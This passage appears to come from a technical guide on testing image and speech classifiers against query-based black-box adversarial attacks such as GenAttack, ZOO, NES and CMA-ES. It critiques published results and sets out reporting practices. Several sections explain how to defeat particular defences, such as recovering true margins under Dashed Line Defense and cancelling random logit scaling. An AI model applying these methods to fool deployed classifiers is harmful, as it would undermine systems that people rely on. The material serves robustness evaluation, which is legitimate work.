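At the start of the search, a GenAttack mutation is therefore about 50 times as likely as ZOO's test to change the rounded value, and at the end it is about 20 times as likely. GenAttack also mutates thousands of values at once. By a rough estimate, the mutations in one child at the start of the search move about 30,000 of the image's 268,203 values to a new level if values are rounded to 32 levels, and about 7,000 if they are rounded to eight.

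On ImageNet, ZOO can still get some information about the gradient because it also searches over a small grid of noise. In a 32×32 grid, one grid value affects several hundred pixel values. With 32 levels, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of those pixel values crosses a threshold. The resulting estimate is still poor, since it reflects only the one or two pixels that crossed. Dividing a jump of 0.032 by a step of 0.0002 also exaggerates those pixels' effect about 160 times. These occasional crossings may be why ZOO had a few successes against bit-depth reduction.

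Changing one pixel by 0.0001, about a fortieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, usually leaves the JPEG-compressed image identical.

An experiment in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contradicts the claim that gradient estimation can't work on these models. The attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), estimates the gradient by averaging slopes along random directions. For each direction, it adds a small amount to a random half of the pixel values and subtracts it from the others, then gets the model's scores for that image and for one with every change reversed.

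Uesato and colleagues first attacked an undefended ImageNet model, then passed the resulting images through JPEG compression at quality 75. The model classified 15% of the compressed images correctly. When they ran SPSA on the model and the compression together, accuracy fell to 0% with an ε of 2/255 (0.008). That ε is about a nineteenth of the bound GenAttack used against JPEG, although SPSA had the easier, untargeted task.

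Larger random steps help because they smooth out the jumps in the score. Suppose a tester adds random noise between −0.1 and +0.1 to the pixel at 0.46. The pixel then passes the threshold at 0.5 in 30% of cases, compared with 35% if it starts at 0.47. The average score therefore changes gradually as the pixel's starting value changes, even though the score without noise jumps at the threshold.

A tester can check the step-size explanation by rerunning ZOO with a larger step. With 32 levels, a step of 0.0165 in each direction crosses at least one threshold, except for values very close to 0 or 1. With eight levels, the step has to be about 0.072. This is more than an ε of 0.05, but only the final image has to stay within that bound. If ZOO's success rate returns to about 18%, the small step was the problem.

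### When preprocessing makes a model easier to fool

Lapid and colleagues tested the evolutionary QuEry Attack under the same perturbation bound with and without these defences, so their results show the defences' effect more clearly. They attacked Inception-v3 with an ε of 6/255 (0.024), counted any wrong class as a success and used only images that the model still classified correctly after the preprocessing.

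| Preprocessing | CIFAR-10: success rate, median queries | ImageNet: success rate, median queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0%, 428 | 99.5%, 276 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 93.5%, 287 | 99.5%, 311 |
| Bit depth of 3 | 96.0%, 72 | 99.5%, 145 |
| Averaging over a 5-pixel window | 99.0%, 6 | 99.5%, 144 |

JPEG made almost no difference on ImageNet, and the other two steps roughly halved the number of queries the attack needed. On CIFAR-10, all three made the model easier to attack. Rounding to eight levels can do this by amplifying noise. The attack's starting stripes move each value by 0.024. This pushes about 16% of values over a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 0.143. The root-mean-square change that reaches the classifier is 0.058, about 2.5 times what it would be without rounding.

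The networks may also have been less certain on rounded or blurred images because they had been trained on ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues found that transformations protect a network better if it is trained on transformed images too.

### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. In ensemble adversarial training, the examples come from other, already trained models. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 model trained this way, using the same 100 images, target classes and ε of 0.05 as for the ordinary version. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of the images with a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as for the ordinary version.

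This is a weak result for the defence, but ensemble training trains a model to resist a different threat, perturbations made to fool other models. It was the most effective defence against such transferred attacks in a 2017 competition. The training doesn't include perturbations optimized against the model itself, which are the kind GenAttack searches for.

The test also revealed no gradient masking. A white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded on all 100 images, so a tester with access to the model's weights would have found the weakness without a genetic search.

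A stronger method makes new adversarial examples against the model itself throughout training. It looks for weights θ that solve this problem, where y is the correct label:

minimize over θ the average of [ the largest loss(x + δ, y; θ) with every change in δ at most ε ]

Projected gradient descent approximates the largest loss for each image at the model's current weights, so the perturbations used in adversarial training change as the model changes.

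On CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues compared training a model on strong attacks against itself with cascade training, which uses strong examples from an earlier model but only single-step attacks against the model being trained. At an ε of 0.015, the cascade model correctly classified about 15% of images under attack, while the model trained on strong attacks against itself correctly classified over 70%. The gap is large, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

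### Evolutionary attacks on strongly trained models

Models trained on strong attacks against themselves are harder for a genetic attack to fool, since their robustness doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. Uesato and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255. Its accuracy was 47% under projected gradient descent and 51% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. SPSA succeeded and projected gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of images. A tester should expect this pattern from a model without gradient masking.

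Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) found a different pattern in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*. They used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy related to the genetic algorithm. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, rather than recombining a population. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images against a CIFAR-10 model trained with projected gradient descent, with an ε of 8/256 and a limit of 20,000 queries.

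CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images, and its faster version used a median of 740 queries. The parsimonious attack, a search that sets every perturbation value to +ε or −ε, succeeded on 42%. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 36%, despite having full access to the weights.

Meunier and colleagues describe the 36% as the state of the art for white-box attacks, but it is a warning sign by the test that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The model may mask its gradients, or the gradient attack may have been too weak. A weak attack is more likely, because this one took only 20 steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as each attack needed to converge. The model's true robustness is therefore probably lower than any of the three figures suggests. Athalye and colleagues also advise counting an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

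Lapid and colleagues report much higher success rates against two models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers.

| Model | ε | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (ImageNet) | 6/255 | 93.5% | 1,187 |
| WideResNet-50-2 (ImageNet) | 12/255 | 98.0% | 98 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 12/255 | 85.0% | 487 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 18/255 | 94.5% | 156 |

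The QuEry Attack paper concludes that its attack breaks strongly defended models, but the bounds it set on image changes are probably too large to support that. The paper doesn't give the bounds the models were trained to withstand. RobustBench's standard limits are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and every test in the table allowed changes at least 1.5 times as large.

The choice of images may also have inflated the success rates. Lapid and colleagues reused the 200 images per dataset from their earlier experiments, which they had chosen because ordinary models classified them correctly. They don't say whether they checked that the robust models also classified them correctly. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and any image that a model already got wrong would count as a success after one query. A tester who repeats the experiment should select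 the images again for each model and include a run at the perturbation bound used in the model's training.

### Combining the two defences

Adversarial training depends on having a strong attack to train against, which is harder to build when the model also rounds its inputs. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on these codes, so the designers wrote their own attack and trained the model against it. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031.

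Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and their attack cut the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The designers' own tests had already shown a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under their white-box attack. If a transferred or genetic attack lowers a model's accuracy more than the attack used in its training, the tester should doubt the training as well as the reported accuracy.

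## Testing models that randomize their inputs or scores

Unlike bit-depth reduction or JPEG compression, some defences add fresh randomness to every query, so the same image can get a different score each time. A genetic attack chooses parents by comparing scores, so it may breed from a poor candidate whose score the randomness raised and drop a better one. Copying the highest-scoring candidate unchanged into the next generation can make this worse, because that candidate is often the one whose score was raised most.

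### How often noise reverses a comparison

Suppose the true fitness of two candidates differs by g, and every query adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the tester queries each candidate n times and compares the averages, the chance of ranking them the wrong way round is

Φ(−g√n / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 comes from comparing two noisy averages. The table uses g = 0.5 and σ = 1. The last column shows how many generations can be run with 100,000 queries if each generation has six candidates.

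| Queries per candidate (n) | Chance of misranking | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 16,667 |
| 4 | 24% | 4,167 |
| 8 | 16% | 2,083 |
| 16 | 8% | 1,042 |
| 32 | 2.3% | 521 |

Small improvements are very expensive to detect. With a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.5, reaching 2.3% takes 3,200 queries per candidate.

At a selection temperature of τ = 0.1, a score that is too high by one σ multiplies a candidate's odds of selection by e^10, or about 22,000. Averaging each score over 32 queries reduces that factor to about 6. A tester who can't repeat each query many times should therefore raise τ.

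Storing the elite's score saves queries, but on a randomized model it can keep better candidates from replacing the elite. Among six equally good candidates, the one with the highest score looks about 1.27σ better than it is, where σ is the standard deviation of the score noise. If the program stores that score, later children have to beat it, and each lucky score that does raises the bar further. After 100 generations without real progress, the stored score is the highest of about 500 noisy scores and about 3σ too high. A child that is truly better by 1σ then has only a 2% chance of replacing the elite. GenAttack's adaptive schedule would respond to this apparent stall by shrinking the mutations, which narrows the gaps between candidates and causes more misranking.

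GenAttack's pseudocode scores the elite again in every generation, so lucky scores don't keep pushing up the best score on record, but it can still lose a good candidate. If one candidate is better than five equal rivals by 0.5σ, it gets the top score only 29% of the time with one query per candidate, and 92% of the time when 32 queries per candidate are averaged. A tester can improve on this by averaging the elite's scores across generations, leaving out the score that first made it the elite.

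Someone who controls the model's random seed can compare candidates with fewer queries by using the same random draw for every candidate in a generation, then changing it for the next. Similar candidates will often get similar errors, which partly cancel out when their scores are compared.

### GenAttack against total variance minimization

Total variance minimization drops a random half of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest by solving a denoising problem. Alzantot and colleagues attacked it with GenAttack only on CIFAR-10, because the reconstruction is slow. They averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries and allowed an ε of 0.15.

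The attack succeeded on 70% of images, with a median of 188,416 queries (5,888 candidate evaluations, each using 32 queries). Against JPEG compression at the same ε, the median was 3,541 queries. The random defence therefore required about 1.7 times as many candidate evaluations but 53 times as many queries. Alzantot and colleagues don't report results for other numbers of repeats, so the attack may have needed fewer than 32. The median of 188,416 exceeds their stated limit of 100,000 queries for CIFAR-10. Perhaps they counted candidates rather than queries toward that limit, or raised it for this test.

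The defence cut accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40% because the network had not been retrained on reconstructed images. Few people would deploy a model that inaccurate, and GenAttack's success rate against a retrained one has not been measured.

Alzantot and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model returns the target label three times in a row. This rule is stricter than accepting a single target label, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable adversarial example. An image that gets the target label half the time passes the check 12.5% of the time. If the program repeats the check for ten generations, the image has a 74% chance of passing at least once.

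Average fitness can be misleading too. Suppose one candidate has log margins of +1, +1 and −8 in three queries, and another has −0.5 every time. The first has the lower average, −2, but it gets the target label twice and the second never does. Averages are useful for guiding the early search, but the final choice should depend on how often each candidate gets the target label.

### Small random noise on every input

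The four newer defences below aim specifically to disrupt attacks that rely on queries. The papers that introduce them don't test genetic attacks, so GenAttack's performance against these defences is unmeasured. The claims in this section about how genetic attacks would fare are inferred from how the defences work.

The simplest randomized defense adds a little Gaussian noise to each input. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. At 0.02, clean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

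They argue that the defence works best when its noise is large relative to the attacker's steps, which suggests it would work well against GenAttack. GenAttack's mutations on ImageNet have a root-mean-square size of about 0.008 per noise value at the start and 0.0014 at their minimum, so defence noise of 0.02 is about 2.4 times as large at first and 15 times as large later. The 96×96 grid should help the attack somewhat, because its noise moves neighbouring pixels together while the defence's noise partly cancels out.

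The theory behind the defence is less conclusive than it looks. For an attack that keeps a change only if the score improves, Qin and colleagues prove that

chance of a wrong decision ≤ 2Lν√d / |h|

where L limits how fast the score can change, d is the number of pixel values and h is the true change in score. This is an upper bound, so it would also hold if the defence never misled the attack. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, make the same objection.

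Qin and colleagues gave seven attacks a fixed limit of 10,000 queries and tried 1, 5 and 10 repeats per input, with ν set to 0.02. Ten repeats raised Square Attack's success rate from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet. But on ImageNet, ten repeats lowered the success rate of a natural evolution strategy from 24% to 22%, because they left the attack fewer steps.

That evolution strategy also used steps of only 0.001, a twentieth of the defence's noise. In a separate comparison, where Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and number of repeats for each attack, the strategy succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 75% of ImageNet images. A tester should therefore try larger mutations before adding more repeats. Steps can also be too large. On an undefended ImageNet model, raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 increased this attack's failure rate from 5% to 23%.

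Byun, Go and Kim (2021) studied the same defence in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. On ImageNet, noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks from 87.9% to 10.0% after 20,000 queries, and clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. They conclude that repeating queries is counterproductive when the total budget stays the same, but their results support this only for small budgets. The table shows a label-only attack, HopSkipJump, on CIFAR-10.

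| Total queries | Success with single queries | Success with repeated queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 repeats) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 repeats) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 repeats) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 repeats) |

When the attack queried each input only once, it almost stopped improving after 50,000 queries, but it kept improving when it repeated queries. The point at which repeating queries becomes worthwhile could be quite different for a genetic attack.

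Byun and colleagues also discuss accepting a new candidate only if it beats the old one by a set threshold. In a genetic attack, this would stop children from replacing the elite because of small chance differences in score, but it would also reject some small real improvements.

The average score under noise can differ from the score without noise, however many times the attacker repeats a query. This doesn't matter when testing a deployed system, because the system adds noise to every input and the tester wants to know the average score under that noise.

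Noise combines well with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues added noise of 0.05 to an adversarially trained model, which lowered Square Attack's success rate from 50% to 27% but also lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4%.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) leaves the input unchanged and multiplies all the logits by a random positive number m, drawn anew for each query. This preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy doesn't drop. But it also multiplies the log of the ratio between any two class probabilities by m, and therefore scales the margin that many attacks use as their fitness.

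If two candidates have log margins of −1.0 and −1.1 and m is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, the worse candidate looks better 45% of the time with one query each and still about 23% of the time with 32. GenAttack's usual log ratio behaves similarly when one rival class has most of the remaining probability.

A tester can remove this randomness with fewer queries if the model returns at least three class scores. Suppose the logits are 1 for the target, 3 for the original class and 0 for a third class. The target is 2 below the original, and the original is 3 above the third class. Scaling by m changes these differences to 2m and 3m, but their ratio is still 2/3. With more classes, a tester can divide the target's margin by the standard deviation of all the logits, or of the log probabilities, which also cancels m. This new fitness has the same sign as the old margin and gives each candidate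 the same value every time, but it isn't identical to the margin because the spread of the logits varies between images. Dashtbani and colleagues' test against an informed attacker only averages repeated queries, so how well this fitness works hasn't been measured.

Rounding can defeat the method. In another version of the defence, m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, which usually pushes the top probability to almost 100% and the others to zero, so someone who sees only these probabilities learns little more than the label. The reported calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.5%. The higher figure equals the model's error rate, as one would expect if the model were nearly always fully confident.

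With a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 60% with the narrower range and to 43% with the wider one. In a separate test limited to 1,000 iterations, ten repeats raised the success rate from 40% to 55% with the narrower range but only from 36% to 43% with the wider one.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' defence isn't random in its default form. It changes the margin between the top two classes so that a smaller reported margin often belongs to a worse candidate. It divides the range of true margins into intervals of length 6, and each interval into narrow strips. Alternate strips use different formulas. In the first interval, with the default settings, the two are

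upper branch: reported margin = 1.8 + 0.7 × true margin

lower branch: reported margin = 1.8 − 0.3 × true margin

An untargeted attack tries to push the true margin below zero. Three candidates might look like this:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | upper | 3.20 |
| 0.9 | lower | 1.53 |

The attack would keep the first candidate, which is the furthest from success. No better candidate in the same interval can have a reported margin below 0.60, so the first remains the elite until another candidate changes the label or a worse one gets an even lower reported margin. Repeating the queries doesn't help, because the model returns the same answer each time.

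In this interval, the upper branch produces only values above 1.8 and the lower branch only values below it, so a tester who knows the settings can recover the true margin exactly. For a reported margin of 0.60, the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60) / 0.3 = 4.0. The same calculation works in every interval once the tester subtracts the interval's starting point. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' argument that attackers can't tell which branch a reported margin comes from, although an outsider would first have to estimate the settings from queries.

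Their experiments don't include this calculation. They ran Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with a limit of 2,500 queries and four rules for accepting candidates. On a WideResNet with the defence, the standard rule left accuracy at 72.3%, compared with 1.6% without the defence. The most effective rule, which often accepts worse candidates as in simulated annealing, left accuracy at 60.9%.

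The same rule left the undefended model at 58.1% accuracy, so it was a weak attack that made little use of the scores. Its result isn't a reliable worst case for the defence. GenAttack may also escape some traps because it sometimes breeds from lower-scoring candidates, but its low temperature makes such choices uncommon.

The defence keeps every label, so clean accuracy doesn't fall, but confidence can change a lot. With two classes, a true margin of 4.0 gives 98% confidence, while the reported margin of 0.60 gives 65%. A random version chooses between the branches independently for each query. Fu and colleagues advise against it because an attacker can repeat a query until both answers appear. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely. The correct average is three, so the random version is even weaker than they suggest.

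Adversarial Attack on Attackers, an earlier defence from 2022, reshapes the reported margin into a wave. Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both defeated much of its protection, also with an attack designed for the defence, by switching between minimizing and maximizing the margin whenever the attack stalled. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

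### Gradient confusion

The gradient confusion defence from Javeri and colleagues is also deterministic. It uses the model's gradients to alter the returned probabilities, so that the input changes that seem to help an attack point in a different direction, away from those that do. If the alteration would change the top class, the defence corrects it, so accuracy on clean inputs stays the same. Inference takes about 15% longer.

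Let θ be the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the altered scores. For very small random steps, the probability that the attack misjudges whether a step helps is θ/180°. In traces of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, which gives an error rate of about 15%. An angle of 50°, which is common on ImageNet, gives 28%. Most comparisons are still correct, so the defence slows the search without reversing it. Repeating a query doesn't reduce these errors, as it would random ones. The formula is only a rough guide for GenAttack, because its mutations are not very small.

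Javeri and colleagues compared several defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a limit of 1,000 queries. The SignHunter attack searches for the sign of each gradient value, and BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 81% | 66% | 83% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47% | 21% | 52% |
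| Gradient confusion | 31% | 15% | 39% |

Gradient confusion did best in all three columns, but the tests covered only short attacks. The limit of 1,000 queries is less than a tenth of the median number GenAttack needed for targeted success on an undefended ImageNet model, so these results are weak evidence about longer searches.

Javeri and colleagues tested their defence on a vision transformer against informed attackers, using two modified versions of Square Attack. They give the higher of the two success rates, 30%, as the worst case, but the standard version had already succeeded on 34%. The worst case is therefore at least 34%, still slightly below the 36% for Random Logit Scaling. One of the modified attacks averages ten queries per candidate, which only wastes queries because the defence is deterministic.

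Javeri and colleagues set a limit of 0.5 on the total absolute change in the probabilities, but on ImageNet the change averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. The final normalization and label correction may explain the excess.

### Attack the original scores when the labels don't change

Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all preserve the predicted label, so an input that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one. A tester who can switch off the defence should attack the original scores, then submit the results to the complete system as a check. Attacking the original scores measures the model's robustness, while attacking the altered scores measures how many queries an outsider needs to fool it.

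An outsider can also ignore the scores and run a label-only attack. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that their defences don't stop such attacks. Unlike these defences, input noise can change the label, so the tester has to check every result with the noise switched on.

### Random noise and the keyword spotter

Random noise looks extremely effective against the genetic attack on spoken commands. In *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, Dong, Yan and Wang (2021) added noise, including Gaussian noise, to clips the attack had already produced, then passed them to the recognizer.

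| Noise intensity | Clips still recognized as the target | Accuracy on normal clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 11.6% | 93.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 92.6% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 90.8% |

The noise intensities appear to be in 16-bit sample units, the same scale on which the attack can change each sample by up to 255. Even the faintest noise halved the success rate, probably because the genetic attack stops as soon as the target word gets the highest score. Its clips are therefore only just adversarial, and a small disturbance can undo them.

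Dong and colleagues didn't rerun the attack with the noise in place, so the 2.1% doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could average the scores from several queries per candidate and keep searching until the target word scores well above the others.

The same problem affects a comparison with 8-bit reduction, which left 2.8% of the attacks working, with accuracy at 92.0%. Reducing the audio to 8 bits removes the low bits that the genetic attack changes. An attacker who expected this would change higher bits.

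Adding noise can also help detect adversarial clips. Dong and colleagues compare the recognizer's output before and after adding noise and flag clips whose output changes a lot. They report a detection rate of up to 94%, again for attacks that didn't try to avoid detection. An adversarial clip that still fools the recognizer after noise is added would be harder to detect this way.

### How to report a result on a randomized model

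A success rate on a randomized model can't be interpreted without knowing how many chances each input had to succeed. Reporting that number also makes the result easier to reproduce.

1. **Measure the unaltered inputs first.** Query each one repeatedly and record how often the model returns the correct label and the target label. If a clean image already gets the target label in 10% of queries, a single hit after the attack means little.

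2. **Keep the search separate from the final check.** Freeze the adversarial example when the search ends, then test it with fresh queries. Three hits out of three are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Thirty out of thirty put it above 90%.

3. **Choose the threshold for success in advance.** For example, count an image as a success if at least half of 100 fresh queries return the target. Report the average hit rate as well, because an attacker who can resubmit an input doesn't need a reliable one. At a hit rate of 20%, five independent tries give a 67% chance of at least one success.

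4. **Count every query.** Give the number of candidates scored, the repeats per candidate and the total, including checks during the search. List the queries for the final check separately.

5. **Vary the repeats and the mutation size with the total budget fixed.** Run the whole search with several random seeds, since one lucky run can look like a better setting.

6. **State what the attack knew.** Give the distribution of the noise or the settings of the score-altering step, and say whether the attack used them. If the defence preserves labels, report the success rate on the original scores next to the one on the altered scores.

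## Judging a genetic attack against other methods

Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack needs about 237 times fewer queries than ZOO to fool Inception-v3. The medians are 11,081 queries for GenAttack and 2,611,456 for ZOO, though their ratio is 236. This comparison is weak evidence of how good genetic attacks are today, because the two medians cover different sets of images and ZOO is far from the strongest competitor.

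### What the comparison with ZOO leaves out

Each median covers successful attacks only. GenAttack succeeded on all 100 test images and ZOO on 18, which were probably among the easiest.

One way to include the failures is to count each one as using the full query limit. GenAttack's median stays the same, since it had no failures. ZOO failed on 82 images, so its median becomes its query limit. Alzantot and colleagues don't state that limit, but it must be at least 2.6 million queries, because half of ZOO's successes took at least that many.

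| Images counted | GenAttack | ZOO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, as published | 11,081 | 2,611,456 | 236 |
| All 100, each attack with its own limit | 11,081 | at least 2.6 million | at least 236 |
| All 100, both limited to 1,000,000 queries | 11,081 | 1,000,000 | 90 |
| All 100, both limited to 100,000 queries | 11,081 | 100,000 | 9 |

GenAttack is clearly better in every row, but the ratio depends mostly on the query limit, so the success rate at a fixed number of queries is easier to interpret. Within 1,000,000 queries, its limit in this test, GenAttack succeeded on 100% of images. ZOO succeeded on at most 9% within the same number, because half of its 18 successes took more queries.

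Counting the failures helps GenAttack here, but it can also reverse a conclusion. Javeri and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, Square Attack's average fell from 112 queries on an undefended model to 11 on a model with their gradient confusion defence. This happened because the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 31%, which left only the easiest images in the average. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the limit in that test, the average instead rises from 118 to 696.

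A test on 100 images also leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 96% to 100% for GenAttack and about 11% to 27% for ZOO. For a median over 100 images, the interval runs from the 40th-fastest image to the 61st. ZOO's median comes from only 18 images, so its interval runs from the 5th to the 14th. This uncertainty is too small to cast doubt on a 236-fold difference, but it matters a lot for differences of 15% or 25%.

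The two attacks also had slightly different tasks. ZOO has no fixed ε and looks for a perturbation with a small L2 distance. Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's ε to 0.05 to match the average L∞ distance of ZOO's successful images, so some of ZOO's perturbations were larger than GenAttack's bound and some smaller.

### NES and AutoZOOM

Two attacks from about the same time estimate the gradient much more cheaply than ZOO does. NES, which stands for natural evolution strategy, averages slopes along random directions, as SPSA does. With u for the random noise, σ for a small step size and F for the score, the estimate is:

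gradient ≈ average of [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / (2σ) × u

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates the gradient from random directions and uses the estimate for projected gradient descent. Despite its name, it doesn't breed candidates. AutoZOOM also estimates the gradient from random directions, but in a smaller search space. Alzantot and colleagues say AutoZOOM motivated GenAttack's use of a small grid of noise.

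They give these figures for Inception-v3, all measured at the first success.

| Attack | Median queries | L2 distance per pixel | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.00023 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.00081 | 0.75 |
| NES | 14,737 | 0.00019 | 0.05 |

GenAttack's median is 25% lower than NES's at the same ε, but its L2 distance is 21% larger. The table gives no success rates for the other two attacks, so their failures cannot be included.

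The gap could also be partly due to chance. In a later test of three attacks on Inception-v3, the mean number of queries was about 1.4 times the median, which roughly indicates how much the number varies between images. With that much variation, if two equally good attacks were each tested on a different set of 100 images, their medians would be as far apart as GenAttack's and NES's about one time in 20, and as far apart as GenAttack's and AutoZOOM's about one time in four. Testing both attacks on the same images would reduce the role of chance, but Alzantot and colleagues don't say whether they did.

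AutoZOOM's perturbations were larger by both measures, with an L∞ distance 15 times GenAttack's. A further stage of AutoZOOM shrinks them but takes many more queries, so the comparison probably understates GenAttack's advantage at equal distortion. The comparison doesn't show how AutoZOOM would perform with an ε of 0.05, which it wasn't designed for.

GenAttack's lead over NES may come more from searching a smaller space, a low-resolution grid, than from breeding candidate images. Without the grid and the falling mutation rates, GenAttack needed a median of 97,493 queries, over six times the figure for NES, which perturbs the image at full resolution. Comparing the two with NES on the same grid would be a fairer test of the genetic algorithm.

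The NES figure from its own paper gives a different impression. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports 99.2% targeted success on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ε of 0.05 and a mean of 24,780 queries. That mean is 2.2 times GenAttack's median, but a few difficult images usually pull a mean well above the median.

The eight failed attacks each used up to 1,000,000 queries, so together they account for 8,000 queries per image. If the published mean excludes them, the true mean was about 32,600 queries per image. If it includes them, the successful attacks averaged about 16,900.

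The same problem affects GenAttack's results on CIFAR-10, where its median was 804 queries. It failed on 3.5% of images, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image, and those failures alone add 3,500 queries to its average per image. That average is more useful than the median for planning tests of a whole dataset with a fixed number of queries.

### Evolution strategies with tiled noise

Meunier and colleagues divide the image into square tiles and give every pixel in a tile the same noise. Their main targeted tests used 50 tiles, apparently along each side. That leaves 7,500 numbers to search over in a colour image, compared with 27,648 in GenAttack's grid.

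Their strongest optimizer, CMA-ES, draws its candidates from a distribution shaped by a covariance matrix that records which values tend to be worth changing together. It updates the matrix every round, so later candidates vary more in the directions that worked. GenAttack mutates each value independently, so it has no comparable record of useful directions. But the calculations for CMA-ES are slow, since a matrix for 7,500 values has about 56 million entries. A faster diagonal version learns only a separate step size for each value.

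CMA-ES needs an unlimited search space, so the attack passes each value through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that ranges between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by ε. This keeps each value between −ε and ε without clipping.

The simplest of their methods, the (1+1) evolution strategy, has one parent and one child. It doubles the step size after every improvement and divides it by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, after every failure, so the step size stays steady when one child in five is an improvement. Unlike GenAttack's schedule, which can only make mutations smaller, this rule can also make them larger, and it adjusts them after every query.

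Meunier and colleagues tested targeted attacks against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries per image. Their published average query counts must leave out failures, because the last attack in the table failed on 35.8% of images and its average would otherwise be at least 35,800. The final column includes failures, counting each as 100,000 queries.

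| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 100% | 4,692 | 6,662 | 6,662 |
| Parsimonious attack | 100% | 5,116 | 7,184 | 7,184 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 94.0% | 3,797 | 6,768 | 12,400 |
| (1+1) evolution strategy | 83.2% | 6,049 | 9,789 | 24,900 |
| Bandits | 92.5% | 18,053 | 25,341 | 30,900 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, only +ε or −ε | 64.2% | 4,619 | 8,957 | 41,600 |

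Diagonal CMA-ES has the lowest median query count, but its average is nearly twice that of full CMA-ES when failures are included. The attack in the last row has the second-lowest median and the highest average. Meunier and colleagues attribute its failures to allowing only the extreme values +ε and −ε. That can't be the whole explanation, because the parsimonious attack has the same restriction and succeeded every time.

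CMA-ES used 522 fewer queries on average than the parsimonious attack, a 7% reduction. The abstract gives the improvement as 800 queries. By a rough estimate, the 522-query gap could be due to chance even with 1,000 images, so the two attacks are better treated as about equally efficient.

Both had medians less than half of GenAttack's 11,081, a difference much too large to be chance. The tests also used the same classifier design, ε and random choice of target class. But GenAttack wasn't part of the later test, and the images and probably the trained weights were different, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack that came after NES and also uses tiles, had a median of 18,053 in the later test, above the 14,737 that Alzantot and colleagues report for NES, which hints that the later test wasn't simply easier.

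The untargeted results are less informative. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, CMA-ES succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 259 queries, while one discrete version had a median of 20. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of tiles often fools the classifier without any search, so a very low median may be due more to the starting noise than to the optimizer.

### Square Attack

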